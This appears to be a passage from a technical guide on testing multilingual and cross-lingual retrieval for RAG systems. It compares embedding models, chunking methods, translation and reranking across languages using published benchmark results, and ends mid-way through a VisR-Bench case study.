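2. Ask the same questions of every handbook, such as how much notice an employee must give. Native speakers should phrase them, and mark whether each answer lies in the first, middle or final third. Keep enough questions for each third.
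3. Split every handbook in four ways: at a fixed length, at sentence ends, at headings, and at a fixed length with the title and heading added to each chunk. Set the fixed length by the amount of content, since token counts differ between languages.
4. Search one handbook at a time with the same embedding model, and record top-3 accuracy for each combination of language, origin, answer position and splitting method.

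The important comparison is between native and translated handbooks in the same language. Suppose splitting at headings instead of at a fixed length raises top-3 accuracy from 60% to 75% on native Japanese handbooks, but only from 70% to 75% on translated ones. The ten-point larger gain on native handbooks would suggest that their organisation makes the splitting method matter more. If the gains were about equal, organisation would probably not be a reason to choose a different splitter for Japanese. Translated text also differs from native text in wording, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with BM25 and a second embedding model. If the extra gain appears with only one search method, wording is a likelier explanation.

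An organisation can do a smaller check in a day. A speaker of the language reads 50 random chunks without the surrounding text and marks each one where they can't tell who or what it is about. If they mark more than a few, the team should add titles and headings to the chunks and rerun its test questions.

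## Comparing embedding models in one language at a time

Leaderboards usually rank embedding models by their average score over many languages, and a model with a good average can still do poorly in the one language an organisation needs. For example, BGE-M3 and pplx-embed-v1-late-0.6b both average 69.6 out of 100 on MIRACL, but in Telugu BGE-M3 scores 86.3 and the other model scores 76.9. Organisations should choose a model based on evidence from the language they need.

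### How a multilingual model learns to search

A developer usually starts with a backbone, a language model trained to predict missing words in text from many languages. The developer then trains the backbone to search, using pairs of a query and a passage that answers it.

In contrastive learning, the model sees a query, the right passage and some wrong ones. Training moves the query's vector towards the right passage and away from the others. The usual loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

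loss = −ln( e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(sᵢ/τ) )

Here s₊ is the similarity between the query and the right passage, and the sum runs over all passages, right and wrong. A lower temperature τ puts more weight on the wrong passages most similar to the query. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right passage has a similarity of 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.3. The fraction is 403 / (403 + 148 + 20) = 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If training raises the right passage's similarity to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.14.

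Large sets of good query-passage pairs exist mainly in English, so many developers translate them. In *DenseOn with the LateOn*, Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026) started with 665 million English pairs and had a language model translate them into eight languages, including Arabic, German and Swedish. With the translations, the French company LightOn had 2.8 billion pairs for its models. The researchers warn that translation can make the pairs too easy, because the query and passage may end up with the same wording. They added some native pairs, partly from MIRACL's own training questions.

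A small model can also learn by copying a larger one. In *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages*, Dadas, Poświata and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to give a Polish text the same vector that a large model gave its English original.

An embedding model's quality differs between languages because its backbone was pretrained on more text in some than in others, and because search training often covers only a few of them. Translation is also likely to be worst in the languages with the fewest native training pairs. A model of fixed size has to share its capacity among all its languages, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

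### MIRACL scores in 2026

Sourty and colleagues tested 19 models with fewer than 0.7 billion parameters on MIRACL in July 2026. The table shows nDCG@10 multiplied by 100 for five of them. BGE-M3 dates from 2024, the pplx models come from Perplexity, and mLateOn and mDenseOn are LightOn's own. The models with "late" in their names use multiple vectors, and the other three use a single vector.

| Language | BGE-M3 | pplx-embed-v1-0.6b | pplx-embed-v1-late-0.6b | mLateOn | mDenseOn |
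|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 78.9 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 73.7 |
| English | 57.8 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 64.1 | 58.4 |
| French | 59.5 | 59.8 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| German | 57.7 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 54.0 |
| Spanish | 57.3 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 55.4 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 73.4 | 54.5 |
| Chinese | 63.7 | 65.3 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 56.4 |
| Finnish | 77.8 | 76.7 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 52.5 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 54.6 |
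| Indonesian | 56.1 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Japanese | 73.1 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 72.1 | 63.0 |
| Korean | 70.2 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| Persian | 61.3 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Russian | 70.3 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 62.8 |
| Swahili | 78.6 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 57.8 | 42.3 |
| Telugu | 86.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Thai | 82.7 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Yoruba | 82.0 | 82.1 | 87.4 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
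| Average | 69.6 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| Best minus worst | 30.2 | 27.2 | 30.0 | 23.0 | 31.4 |

Each model's scores in its best and worst languages are 23 to 31 points apart, but this spread is weak evidence of which languages a model handles well. BGE-M3 scores 28.5 points higher in Telugu than in English, although it was surely trained on far more English. The 18 languages have separate questions and Wikipedia passages, as *Making a MIRACL* (2022) describes. Some of these sets are easier than others, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

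Five models lead in at least one language. BGE-M3 is first or joint first in seven languages, and mLateOn leads in English, French, German and Spanish. Jina-colbert-v2, which isn't in the table, leads in Hindi (64.7) and Korean (73.6). Someone who picked mLateOn for its English score would lose 20.8 points in Swahili compared with BGE-M3.

The choice of model also matters more in some languages than in others. With two models made for English left out, scores ranged from 45.2 to 64.1 in English and from 0.3 to 86.3 in Telugu.

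### Searching in a language the model was never trained to search

LightOn's two models are useful for comparing single-vector and multi-vector search because they share a backbone and training data. Their search training covered English and the eight translated languages, which leaves out 13 of MIRACL's 18 languages, including Thai, Telugu, Japanese and Russian.

LightOn's own summary, *mDenseOn with the mLateOn*, reports that mLateOn averaged 67.6 and mDenseOn 57.4 on those 13 languages. On MLDR, a test with long documents, mLateOn averaged 66.5 and mDenseOn 36.0 on languages left out of search training. mDenseOn, the single-vector model, did worse on left-out languages even when they shared a script with the training languages. In Finnish, which uses Latin letters, it scored 52.5, while EmbeddingGemma, a single-vector model of the same size, scored 69.3. The two were level in French, which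 was in the training data.

LightOn suggests that separate token vectors preserve more of what the backbone has learned about how languages correspond than a single vector for the whole text does. Its experiments didn't test this explanation directly. The backbone had also probably been trained on text in all these languages, so the result applies to languages that are new to search training and doesn't show how the model would perform on languages it has never seen.

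mLateOn's average was slightly higher on the 13 languages than on the five it was trained to search (65.6), but the 13 are easier in MIRACL. BGE-M3 averages 62.2 on the five and 72.5 on the 13. Measured against BGE-M3, mLateOn is 3.4 points ahead on the five and 4.9 behind on the others. mDenseOn goes from 2.6 points behind to 15 behind. Multi-vector search therefore reduces the loss but doesn't remove it.

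It also depends on the backbone. LFM2.5-ColBERT, another multi-vector model, scored 10.9 in Thai and 0.3 in Telugu.

In *Benchmarking and Building Zero-Shot Hindi Retrieval Model*, Acharya, Murthy and colleagues (2025) present NLLB-E5, another model that supports search without training data in the target language, in this case Hindi.

### Is a model made for one language worth using?

Three studies compared models made for one language with multilingual ones, and their findings seem to disagree. Türkel and colleagues studied Turkish (August 2026), Mekonnen and colleagues Amharic (May 2025), and Dadas and colleagues Polish (September 2026).

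| | Turkish | Amharic | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 300 questions about three documents | About 4,500 news headlines, each with one right article | 41 search tasks |
| Measure | Share of correct final answers | MRR@10 | nDCG@10 × 100 |
| Best single-vector model for the language | TurkEmbed, 78.7% | RoBERTa-Base-Amharic-Embed, 0.775 | PolDense-1B, 64.1 |
| Best multilingual model as released | multilingual-e5-large, 80.0% | multilingual-e5-large-instruct, 0.672 | BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, 63.3 |
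| What the language's own model learned from | Sentence inference and similarity | Headlines from the same news collection | A large model's vectors and over 4.5 million queries |

The Turkish researchers tested every combination of five embedding models, three ways of splitting documents and two answering models, and had an LLM judge mark the resulting 9,000 answers. They compared models with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. They found no significant difference between multilingual-e5-large, TurkEmbed and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. A second Turkish model, Mursit-large, was significantly worse at 75.8%.

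"No significant difference" is a weaker finding than "equivalence", the word the paper uses. With three documents, a real gap of a point or two could go unnoticed. The study scores the final answer, so the answering model can make up for a mediocre search. The significance test treated each model's 1,800 answers as independent, although they come from the same 300 questions, so even Mursit-large's deficit is less certain than it looks.

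The Turkish ranking depended on how the researchers split the documents. With Docling, a tool that keeps tables whole, Mursit-large came first at 83.8%, and the four leading models were within 1.4 points of each other. With fixed-length chunks, Mursit-large came last of the four at 68.8%, and TurkEmbed led with 76.0%.

The Amharic models easily scored highest, but they had been trained on headlines from the same news collection as the test. After the same training, the multilingual Arctic Embed 2.0 overtook the best single-vector Amharic model. The study is therefore better evidence for training on your own kind of documents than for using Amharic-only models. Small models still did well, and the highest score in the study, 0.843, came from a multi-vector model whose Amharic backbone has about 42 million parameters, compared with Arctic's 568 million.

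The Polish study is the strongest evidence for specialisation because it covers many kinds of search. The clearest benefit is that a specialised model can be much smaller. PolDense-400M scored 63.2, almost the same as BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, which has about 9 billion parameters. The best multilingual model from another team with under a billion parameters scored 59.2.

The same researchers also built EuroDense, a model of similar size for nine European languages, which scored 61.2 in Polish. The 2-point difference is probably the best available estimate of what specialisation itself adds, but it is rough because the two models started from different base models, copied different large models and had different amounts of search data.

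A Polish label guarantees nothing, though. Silver-Retriever-Base-v1, an earlier Polish model, scored 53.3, below BGE-M3's 55.8.

The three results are fairly consistent. A model made for one language helps when its developers had a lot of search data in that language or a strong model to copy. TurkEmbed's developers trained it on sentence similarity, which is a different task from search. An organisation with a few tens of thousands of its own query-passage pairs may gain more by training a multilingual model on them than by looking for one made for a single language.

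### Text models and visual retrievers

A visual retriever needs no parser, but it has to read the script itself. *MIRACL-VISION* (Osmulski, Moreira and colleagues, May 2025) compared visual and text retrieval models on Wikipedia pages in 18 languages. The visual models were up to 59.7% less accurate than the text models, and 12.1% less accurate even in English.

Visual models have improved a lot since then. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (Moreira, Ak and colleagues, February 2026) reports results for NVIDIA's new multi-vector models. The table gives nDCG@10 on MIRACL-VISION for two of them and two older models.

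| Language | ColQwen2 | gme-Qwen2-VL-2B | Nemotron ColEmbed V2, 3B | Nemotron ColEmbed V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| English | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Persian | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Swahili | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Telugu | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
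| Yoruba | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Average of 18 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The Arabic score rose from 0.41 to 0.79, a far larger gain than in English. Performance in Telugu is still close to unusable. The larger model isn't always better, since the smaller 3B version is ahead in Telugu and Yoruba.

Moreira and colleagues credit the base models' earlier training and the search queries they translated into other languages. The 3B version builds on a Llama language model and the 8B version on Qwen3-VL. Both learned search from the same pool of about 500,000 examples, so the base model probably explains most of the difference between them in Arabic.

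The 0.79 isn't directly comparable with BGE-M3's 78.9 on the text version of MIRACL, because the two tests use different collections. Moreira and colleagues list only visual models, so their results don't show whether visual search has caught up with text search in Arabic. All six people who created the benchmark also worked on the Nemotron models, so a second test would be useful. Wikipedia text is easy to extract, so the benchmark leaves out the parsing errors that make text search worse on poor scans. A visual retriever may do better on such pages than these scores suggest.

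The 8B model also needs a lot of storage, about 5,900 gigabytes to index a million pages, compared with 3.8 gigabytes for a single-vector visual model from the same company. Shortening each vector from 4,096 numbers to 128 cut the index to 184 gigabytes and kept 95% of the accuracy. That experiment used English and French documents, so an organisation with Arabic or Thai pages would have to repeat it.

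*SERVAL* (2025) describes a compromise in which a vision model writes a description of each page and an ordinary text model searches the descriptions. This approach could work for scripts that visual retrievers read badly, as long as the vision model can read them.

### How the averaging method and the datasets change a ranking

Two sensible ways of averaging scores can rank models differently. Dadas and colleagues compared models on 150 tasks in nine languages. Averaged over tasks, Jina's smallest v5 model beat Voyage-4-Nano by 59.2 to 58.1. Averaged over languages, Voyage led by 61.8 to 61.7. Polish, Dutch and Russian supply 92 of the 150 tasks, and Voyage was weaker in all three. Neither average is relevant to someone who needs only German, where Voyage led by 4 points.

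Ranking models by number of wins gives yet another order. In the MIRACL table, mLateOn beats pplx-embed-v1-0.6b in 10 of the 18 languages but has a lower average, mostly because of Swahili and Yoruba. Likewise, when one language has several datasets, a single bad result can pull down the average of a model that usually wins.

In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (May 2026), Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov measured how much such choices matter. They applied the 15 ranking methods from their Slavic study to English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. They also varied the datasets by grouping correlated ones, as in that study, and drawing one at random from each group. They did this three times and ranked the models again.

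The rankings correlated with those on the public leaderboard at 0.50 to 0.92 for retrieval, depending on the language and method, and at 0.85 to 0.98 for matching translated sentences. Retrieval is therefore one of the tasks for which a leaderboard position is least dependable.

The results also depended on which models the study included. It kept only open models whose developers reported no training on the test datasets. Among these, bilingual-embedding-large and jina-embeddings-v3 led retrieval most consistently. Both are fairly small, although much larger models led most other tasks. Few models remained after the filter, and the top ten for French search included one tuned for Arabic and another tuned for Russian.

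A stable rank also doesn't guarantee a high score. On Dadas and colleagues' nine French tasks, jina-embeddings-v3 scored 58.0, more than 5 points behind EuroDense. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues' results can help a tester judge how far to trust a ranking, but other sources are better for finding the strongest candidates.

The type of dataset can greatly change a model's score in a language, and can reverse which of two languages it scores higher in. Pplx-embed-v1-0.6b scored 61.5 on Hindi passages in MIRACL but 2.2 on long Hindi documents in MLDR. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored higher in Arabic (70.2) than in English (52.1) on MIRACL, but lower in Arabic (42.1) than in English (65.1) on *PosIR*, whose Arabic documents are machine translations from English.

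Most languages don't allow such comparisons. Of the 1,037 languages in the leaderboard data, 798 had only one dataset, usually for matching translations.

### Choosing a model for one language

1. Start from the row for your language and ignore the average. Take the three or four models at the top, and add BM25 as a baseline. If no benchmark covers the language, include a model trained on many languages, such as BGE-M3, and a multi-vector model with a multilingual backbone.
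2. Find out what lies behind each score. Check how many datasets it rests on, whether speakers of the language wrote the questions, and whether the developer trained on that benchmark. LightOn, for example, used MIRACL's training questions in some languages. Look for national benchmarks too. For Hindi, Acharya and colleagues collected 15 datasets covering seven kinds of task.
3. Add a model made for the language if its developers trained it on search and not only on sentence similarity. Add a visual retriever if the parser reads your pages badly.
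4. Have speakers write questions about your own documents and mark the evidence pages. Run every model on the same chunks, at the length the real system will use, and repeat the test with a second splitting method. Report top-k accuracy for the number of chunks that the answering model receives.
5. Compare models question by question. Suppose that, on 200 questions, only model A finds the right page for 18 and only model B for 8. McNemar's test gives (|18 − 8| − 1)² / (18 + 8) = 3.1. A value below 3.84 isn't significant at the usual 5% level, so A's lead of 5 percentage points could be chance.
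6. Try the cheapest candidate with a reranker. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) reports that a reranker with 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's average on MIRACL from 59.9 to 71.1, which is higher than any embedding model in the table above achieves alone. Check how often the evidence is among the candidates that the reranker receives.
7. Remove one type of document at a time and rank the models again. If the winner keeps changing, or the best models are too close to separate, choose among them by licence, speed and index size.

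## Testing questions in one language against documents in another

Many multinational organisations keep one collection for all their offices. The safety manuals may be in English, the supplier contracts in Arabic and the inspection reports in German, while an employee in Bangkok searches them in Thai. The MIRACL scores in the previous section don't cover such searches.

A model has to recognise that a passage in another language answers the question. It also has to rank that passage fairly against passages in every other language, and a model that is good at matching questions to passages can still rank them unfairly.

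### Why the right passage can lose to a weaker one

Similarity scores in a shared embedding space often depend partly on the language of a text, though they should depend only on its meaning. Suppose an English question scores 0.62 against the Arabic clause that answers it, and no other Arabic clause scores above 0.55. A system that searched only the Arabic documents would rank the right clause first. But the collection also contains 30 English clauses on related subjects, which score between 0.63 and 0.70 partly because they are in English. All 30 rank above the answer, so a system that retrieves 20 passages does not retrieve it.

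An organisation can deal with this in several ways, and can combine them.

| Option | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the question | Translates it into each document language and searches each part of the collection | A short question gives the translator little context, and the system has to merge several result lists |
| Translate the documents | Translates the collection into one language before indexing | Translation errors enter the index, and BM25 still needs questions in that language |
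| Multilingual embeddings | Compares the question directly with text in any language | Scores may favour some languages |
| Reranking | Reads the question and each candidate together | It can't recover a passage that the search missed |
| Quota per language | Reserves a number of places in the results for each language | Some places go to languages that have no answer |

*Simple Yet Effective Neural Ranking and Reranking Baselines for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (2023) reports that machine-translated questions were not consistently worse than human translations for Persian and Russian, but gave noticeably worse results for Chinese. To measure the effect of machine translation, a tester can copy the BM25 runs in *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), which covers a search competition run by the US standards institute NIST. The organisers searched the original documents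 with human-translated questions and with machine-translated ones, then searched translated documents with the English questions.

### The loss between Arabic and English

Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) built two test collections from public United Arab Emirates websites for *The Cross-Lingual Cost*. One contains 390 laws (about 1.5 million words) and the other travel information from the foreign ministry (about 150,000 words). Every document exists in Arabic and English, and the researchers kept one version of each, chosen at random. A program wrote about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on travel, each in a randomly chosen language. Because of this random assignment, differences between the four combinations of question and document language are unlikely to come from one language having harder documents.

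The table shows top-20 accuracy in per cent for two embedding models, BGE-M3 and multilingual-e5-large.

| Question | Document | Laws, BGE-M3 | Laws, E5 | Travel, BGE-M3 | Travel, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92 | 88 | 93 | 90 |
| Arabic | English | 89 | 51 | 91 | 55 |
| English | Arabic | 56 | 41 | 79 | 64 |
| English | English | 86 | 88 | 93 | 95 |

BGE-M3's scores barely fell when Arabic questions had answers in English documents, but they fell by 30 points or more on the laws when English questions had answers in Arabic documents. A tester who tried only Arabic questions would have missed this problem. E5 did badly in both directions. Worse retrieval also led to fewer correct answers. With BGE-M3, the system correctly answered 68% of English questions about English laws, but 30% of English questions about Arabic laws.

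To find the cause, the researchers reran each search on only the documents in the language of the answer. The gap between language combinations nearly disappeared, so the models could match an Arabic question with an English passage but failed when they had to rank passages from both languages in one list. Searching half the collection is easier, but that would also help same-language questions, so it doesn't explain why most of the gain was in the mixed-language pairs.

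In real use, the language of the answer isn't known in advance, so the researchers tried retrieving a fixed ten passages in Arabic and ten in English. Overall retrieval improved by around 3 to 5% for BGE-M3 and about 20% for E5, with no significant loss on same-language questions.

The quota suited this collection unusually well because about half the documents were in each language. With ten languages and 20 places, each language would get two. Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge that handling uneven collections and more than two languages remains an open problem. One possible approach is to fetch 20 passages per language and use a reranker to choose among them, though this takes more computation for every question.

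### Translation, extra training and reranking compared

*What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute, compares four methods: translating the documents into English, using multilingual embedding models, training such models further, and reranking. It uses three existing datasets: CLIRMatrix, which has Wikipedia articles in eight languages; mMARCO, which has web passages translated into 14 languages; and the Large-Scale dataset, which pairs English questions with documents in 26 other languages. The next table gives the percentage of questions for which the right document was among the first 100 results.

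| Model | CLIRMatrix, original | CLIRMatrix, translated | mMARCO, original | mMARCO, translated | Large-Scale, original | Large-Scale, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-E5 | 48.3 | 19.5 | 77.5 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| LaBSE | 21.4 | 19.0 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 93.5 | 86.9 |
| Nomic | 82.6 | 84.7 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| XLM-R | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

Goworek and colleagues conclude that translating documents does little for embedding search. That is fair for most of their results, but E5 gained 17 points on mMARCO and lost 29 on CLIRMatrix. The gain probably overstates what an organisation would get, because mMARCO's "translated" passages are the English originals. The loss is harder to explain. Nomic improved slightly on the same translations, so bad translation can't be the whole cause. Anyone using E5 would have to test translation on their own documents.

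Translation can also remove competition between documents in different languages. On CLIRMatrix, Japanese questions about English documents got better results in the translated condition, although the right documents had not changed. The researchers think this is because documents in other languages had sometimes ranked above the right one without translation. They also found that E5 favours documents in the question's language almost as strongly as BM25 does, which is consistent with E5's poor results on the Arabic-English collections.

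Extra training helped the weakest model most. XLM-R, which its developers never trained for search, went from 1.6% to 77.1% on mMARCO after training on pairs of questions and documents. Nomic, already trained for search across languages, gained 6 points on CLIRMatrix and lost 4 on mMARCO. Training on single words lowered Nomic's CLIRMatrix score from 82.6% to 31.1%.

The reranking results are mixed and slightly overstate the method's performance. The rerankers reordered BM25's top 100 candidates, and when the right document wasn't among them, the researchers inserted it at rank 100, which a deployed system couldn't do. On mMARCO, the share of questions with the right document in the top ten rose from 17.3% to 83.4% when XLM-R was trained with difficult wrong answers, but fell to 16.1% when it was trained with easy ones.

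The study leaves out question translation, on the grounds that systems can't reliably detect the language and translate fast enough. This objection is weaker for systems where a language model already rewrites each question before searching. The collections are also small, at about 7,000 to 26,000 documents, and a top-100 score on 9,000 documents is a poor guide to whether the right one will be among the ten that the answering model reads.

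### Ten million news articles

The WSDM Cup 2026, a competition held with a conference on web search, set a much larger test. Systems received questions in English, searched about 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian, and ranked results from all three languages in one list. In April 2026 the task page still showed no results, so the evidence comes from two teams' own papers. The teams took opposite approaches to translation.

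Hao and Wang (2026), in *WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval*, searched English machine translations of the articles. A language model added keywords to each question, BM25 found 2,000 candidates, an embedding model ordered them and a reranker sorted the top 20. The system scored 0.403 nDCG@20 on the official test, compared with 0.349 for the organisers' BM25 and 0.395 for MILCO, the organisers' best system in the paper's comparison.

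In *Naver Labs Europe @ WSDM CUP*, Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) searched the documents in their original languages. Their model, SPLARE, represents a text as a weighted list of concepts, such as "asylum seekers", that don't depend on its language. On the 41 development questions, which teams could use while building their systems, it scored 0.498 alone and 0.559 when combined with a similar model and a reranker.

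The 0.559 and the 0.403 are therefore not comparable. On the development questions, before reranking, Hao and Wang's system scored 0.516 and Formal and colleagues' scored 0.517. The two approaches look about equally good on this evidence, although the systems differ in much more than translation. The fall from 0.516 to 0.403 also suggests that the Naver scores would drop on the test questions. Formal and colleagues report a lead of 7.5 points over the embedding model Qwen3-8B-Embed, but they took its score from an earlier benchmark paper. Their figure for MILCO is the same 0.395 that Hao and Wang give for the official test, so the lead probably comes from comparing scores on different questions.

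Reranking the top 100 candidates raised SPLARE's score from 0.498 to 0.545, but reranking the top 1,000 raised it only to 0.536. Developers of systems that collect candidates from many languages should therefore test how many to pass to the reranker.

### Finding page images in another language

Visual retrievers can lose far more accuracy than text models when the question and document are in different languages. Kolavi and Jain (*M3DR*, 2025) tested visual retrievers on 5,870 page images in 22 languages. When questions and pages could each be in any of these languages, their model, NetraEmbed, scored 0.716 nDCG@5, against 0.284 for ColPali-v1.3. The paper calls ColPali the strongest baseline, but it reports 0.435 for Jina-Embeddings-v4, so NetraEmbed's real lead is smaller, though still large.

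The benchmark also favours NetraEmbed, because the model's researchers built the benchmark with the same kind of process that produced their training data. Software translates an English page and redraws it with the same layout, and a vision model writes the questions. The test pages are separate from the training pages, but a model trained on a million such images has an advantage over rivals that weren't trained on them. The scores for individual languages are also imprecise, because there are only about 45 questions per language. Kolavi and Jain report that uncommon pairs, such as Tamil questions about Russian pages, scored 10 to 12% lower than pairs of widely used languages.

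Two older models, ColQwen2 and ColPali-v1.3, scored almost the same when question and page were in the same language (0.413 and 0.410). When the languages could differ, ColQwen2 scored 0.050 and ColPali-v1.3 scored 0.284. The two tests differ in size and in how they grade relevance, so the exact drops mean little, but a same-language score can't replace a cross-lingual test.

ViDoRe V3 found a loss of only 2 to 3 points when the question and the page were in different languages. All its languages use the Latin alphabet, so this result can't be used to predict the loss for Thai questions about English pages.

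### Answers in the wrong language

Even when the search finds the right passage, the answering model may reply in the wrong language. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, translated three question sets into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, checked the translations by hand, and changed only the language of the passages. When the questions were in Chinese, 92.0% of answers were in Chinese with Chinese passages, but only 68.4% were with English passages, although the prompt told the model to answer in Chinese. Most answers in the wrong language were in English, even when the passages were in Arabic or Russian.

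Li and colleagues argue that the models understand the passages but slip into English while writing because English words are so common in their training data. In support of this, translating the stray answers into the intended language raised their overlap with the reference answers. But when GPT-4o compared only the facts, 54.7% of one model's answers to Chinese questions with English passages matched the reference, so many answers had problems besides the language. To reduce the slips, the researchers lower the probability of words in other languages as the model writes. They tested two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and current large models may slip less often.

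If a system answers a Chinese question in English, its score depends on the scoring method. Software that compares words with a Chinese reference marks a correct English answer as wrong. An LLM judge that compares only meaning marks it as correct, so the tester doesn't notice that the user can't read it. Testers need to record the language of each answer separately from whether it is correct.

*MLAIRE* (2026) compared English passages with equivalent passages in the question's language. The same-language passages improved the answers and made the model much more likely to answer in the right language. Favouring passages in the question's language therefore helps when the collection holds the same policy in both languages, but it is harmful when the passage in that language is only loosely related and the answer is in a passage in another language.

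However, search models differ in which document languages they favour. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measured how far a document's rank changed after it was translated into the question's language. Before the paper's correction for bias, this measure often showed a stronger preference for English documents than for documents already in the question's language.

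### Which sources the answer cites

The answering model can also favour a language when it chooses which document to cite. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave models an English question, several relevant English documents and a statement that one of the documents supported. They translated only that document and checked whether the models still cited it. The table shows the percentage of correct citations for three of the six models.

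| Language of the right document | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| French | 76.0 | 79.0 | 77.4 |
| Arabic | 72.6 | 78.4 | 67.3 |
| Bengali | 65.4 | 77.9 | 68.8 |
| Swahili | 54.7 | 74.0 | 67.3 |

Some of the drop may come from the Google Translate translations, since a model can have good reason not to cite a badly translated document. The researchers also found that when a question isn't in English, models favour sources in its language, and that they sometimes cite irrelevant English documents.

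Citation counts from a working pipeline show a similar tilt towards English, but they are weaker evidence. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues) describes a competition in which systems wrote English reports from equal numbers of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian news articles. English articles made up 25% of the collection but 48% of the documents cited by the organisers' own system. They averaged 3,100 characters, against 849 for Chinese articles, so they may simply have contained more of the facts. One team's long reports cited all four languages almost equally, so the tilt isn't inevitable.

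### The matrix to fill in

For each pair of question language and document language, a tester should record top-k accuracy twice, once when the system searches the whole collection and once when it searches only the documents in that document language. Comparing the two scores repeats the experiment of Amiraz and colleagues on the organisation's own documents. The invented numbers below are for a company that passes ten passages to its answering model.

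| Question language | English documents | Arabic documents | Thai documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 / 90 | 58 / 86 | 47 / 52 |
| Arabic | 84 / 87 | 87 / 89 | 44 / 50 |
| Thai | 61 / 85 | 55 / 83 | 79 / 82 |

English questions about Arabic documents score 86 when the system searches only Arabic and 58 when it searches everything. The model can match the two languages but ranks Arabic and English documents badly against each other, so a quota or a reranker with more candidates is worth trying. English questions about Thai documents score only 52 even when the system searches only Thai, while Thai questions about the same documents score 82. A quota would do little here, and the company should translate the question into Thai or try another embedding model.

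To fill in the matrix:

1. Have speakers phrase every question in each question language, so that all the cells in a column use the same questions and the same evidence. Compare cells down a column. A comparison along a row also picks up differences between the documents.
2. If the documents exist in several languages, keep one version of each in the test index, chosen at random. Then run a separate test with all the versions present, count any of them as correct, and record how often the version in the user's language comes first.
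3. Make a second matrix for the answers, with the share that are correct, the share in the question's language and the share that cite the right document.
4. Rerun every cell after adding a quota, a translation step or a reranker, because a change that rescues Arabic documents can push English ones out of the top ten.

Ten languages give 100 pairs of question and document language. Search logs show which pairs employees use, but people who have learned that Thai questions fail may already be typing in English. Testers should therefore also ask a few speakers of each language what they would ask in that language if the search worked.

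## Finding which stage is at fault when one language scores badly

When a system works in Spanish and fails in Arabic, the cause could be the parser, the word processing, the search model, the answering model or the test questions. VisR-Bench, which tests page search in 16 languages, is a good example because a second team reran part of it and reached a different explanation.

### How researchers built VisR-Bench

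For *VisR-Bench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) started with PDFs from the web and extracted the text, tables and figures with the parser Adobe PDF Extract. They kept 373 English documents and 913 in 15 other languages, averaging about 18 pages. For the non-English documents, they gave GPT-4o the text and image content of one page at a time and asked it to write questions in the document's language whose answers appeared in the page's text. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions, each with one evidence page to find within a given document.

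The table shows top-5 accuracy in per cent. BM25 and BGE-M3 searched Adobe's text, while the visual retrievers ColPali and ColQwen2 searched the page images.

| Language | BM25 | BGE-M3 | ColPali | ColQwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 94.3 |
| German | 86.9 | 88.9 | 92.5 | 95.8 |
| Czech | 89.3 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| Japanese | 38.6 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 89.4 |
| Finnish | 71.2 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.8 |
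| Vietnamese | 73.0 | 68.8 | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| Arabic | 21.5 | 26.3 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| Average of 15 | 74.8 | 79.3 | 83.7 | 84.4 |

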